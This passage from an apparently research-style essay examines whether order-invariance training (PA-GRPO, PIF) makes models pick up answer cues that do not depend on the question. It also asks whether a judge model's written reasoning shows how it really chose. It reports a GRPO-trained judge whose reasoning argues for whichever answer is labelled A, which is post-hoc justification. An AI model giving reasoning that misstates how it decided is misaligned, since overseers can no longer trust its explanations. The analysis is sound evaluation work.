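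Options can also make a model perform worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a similar test, and the reasoning models improved substantially. With options, these models often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to support an option. Qwen3-8B without reasoning, however, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without the options.

Zheng and colleagues ran none of these three kinds of test on PA-GRPO, or on the PIF and plain GRPO models they trained for comparison. It is unclear whether anyone has run them on another model trained for order-invariance. Hiding the question would be the easiest test to run first, because it needs no new questions and no second model. Llama 3.1 8B scored close to chance on the Ukrainian exam when the questions were hidden. If it also scored close to chance on MMLU with the questions hidden before PA-GRPO training,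 a clearly higher score on the same test afterwards would show that it had learned cues in the options.

### Could constructed negatives teach new cues?

This check is especially important for PIF because its negatives repeatedly show the model the text of wrong options, always as something to avoid. The model could learn from this what wrong options tend to look like, as well as why they are wrong.

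The risk that the model learns to avoid wrong options without reading the question depends on how the questions are written. If Mars is a wrong answer to one question and the right answer to another, the model has to read the question to answer both correctly. But if wrong options generally differ from right ones in style, the model can lower its loss by learning the style. Qwen3-4B scores 39% on MMLU without the questions, which suggests that MMLU's right and wrong options differ in this way.

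Qwen3-4B learned the same differences from ordinary fine-tuning on right answers, without PIF's penalty. The penalty may strengthen the effect, because much of it acts directly on the wording of wrong options. PIF does avoid one source of new cues, because it reuses the question's own options instead of adding newly written ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3-4B's score without the questions was further above chance there than on MMLU. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options of the Ukrainian questions, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, so far below chance that a model could exploit the new pattern by avoiding options that looked right.

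The way PIF averages probabilities could turn an option's length into a cue. In the earlier example, the negative "C: Mars" had a penalty of only 0.80. If it had eight more content tokens that the model could copy from the prompt with near certainty, the penalty would rise to 3.85. The penalty on long wrong options therefore stays active for longer, though it is spread over more tokens. This could make the model less likely to choose long options, but the loss on long right answers counteracts this, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

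One could test for all of these cues by training two models on the same questions, one with negatives and one without, and comparing their accuracy when they see only the options. Training on pairs of questions that share the same options but have different right answers, such as "Which planet is the largest?" and "Which planet is the smallest?", could prevent the problem, because no rule based on the options alone can answer both correctly. Balepur and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing for tests.

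### Whether written reasoning helps to decide

Reading a model's written reasoning seems a more direct way to find out how it chose. Zheng and colleagues publish an example in which two trained judges compare answers to a riddle about Thomas, who is very healthy but has to go to the hospital every day. The user asks what the reasons could be and why the question is interesting.

Both answers list reasons such as working at the hospital. One then gives six points about why the question is interesting, starting with its paradox, and the other gives five, starting with the assumptions it challenges.

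The judge trained with plain GRPO chose A in both orders. When the six-point answer was A, the judge chose it for covering more angles in more depth. After the swap, its reasoning described this answer, now B, as possibly more detailed, but the judge chose the five-point answer for its structure. In the first order, its reasoning had not mentioned better structure as a strength of the five-point answer. Zheng and colleagues cut several steps from the second reasoning text, so the full version may contain a better argument. Still, the reasoning looks like a justification for a letter the judge was already biased towards.

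Either text looks reasonable on its own, and common checks might not reveal the problem. *Test-Time Reasoners* applied three such checks to models that answered without seeing the question. The models mostly kept their original answers after reasoning, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The paper treats reasoning that passes these checks as only "soft evidence" of how a model chose. The GRPO judge's reasoning would probably pass the prediction check because it clearly argues for A each time, and only swapping the answers reveals that it argues for whichever answer is labeled A.

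The PA-GRPO judge chose the six-point answer in both orders and explained both choices in much the same way, saying the answer was more detailed and made more points. This consistency is an improvement, but a judge that always preferred the answer with more points would have made the same choices. Zheng and colleagues call the six-point answer stronger but don't report which answer people preferred.

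The PA-GRPO judge's reasoning also contains factual errors that depend on the order. In the first order, it counts eight reasons for Thomas's visits in the six-point answer. In the second, it counts seven but then lists eight. None of PA-GRPO's rewards depends on whether the reasoning is accurate, so a miscount does not lower the reward if the verdict is right.
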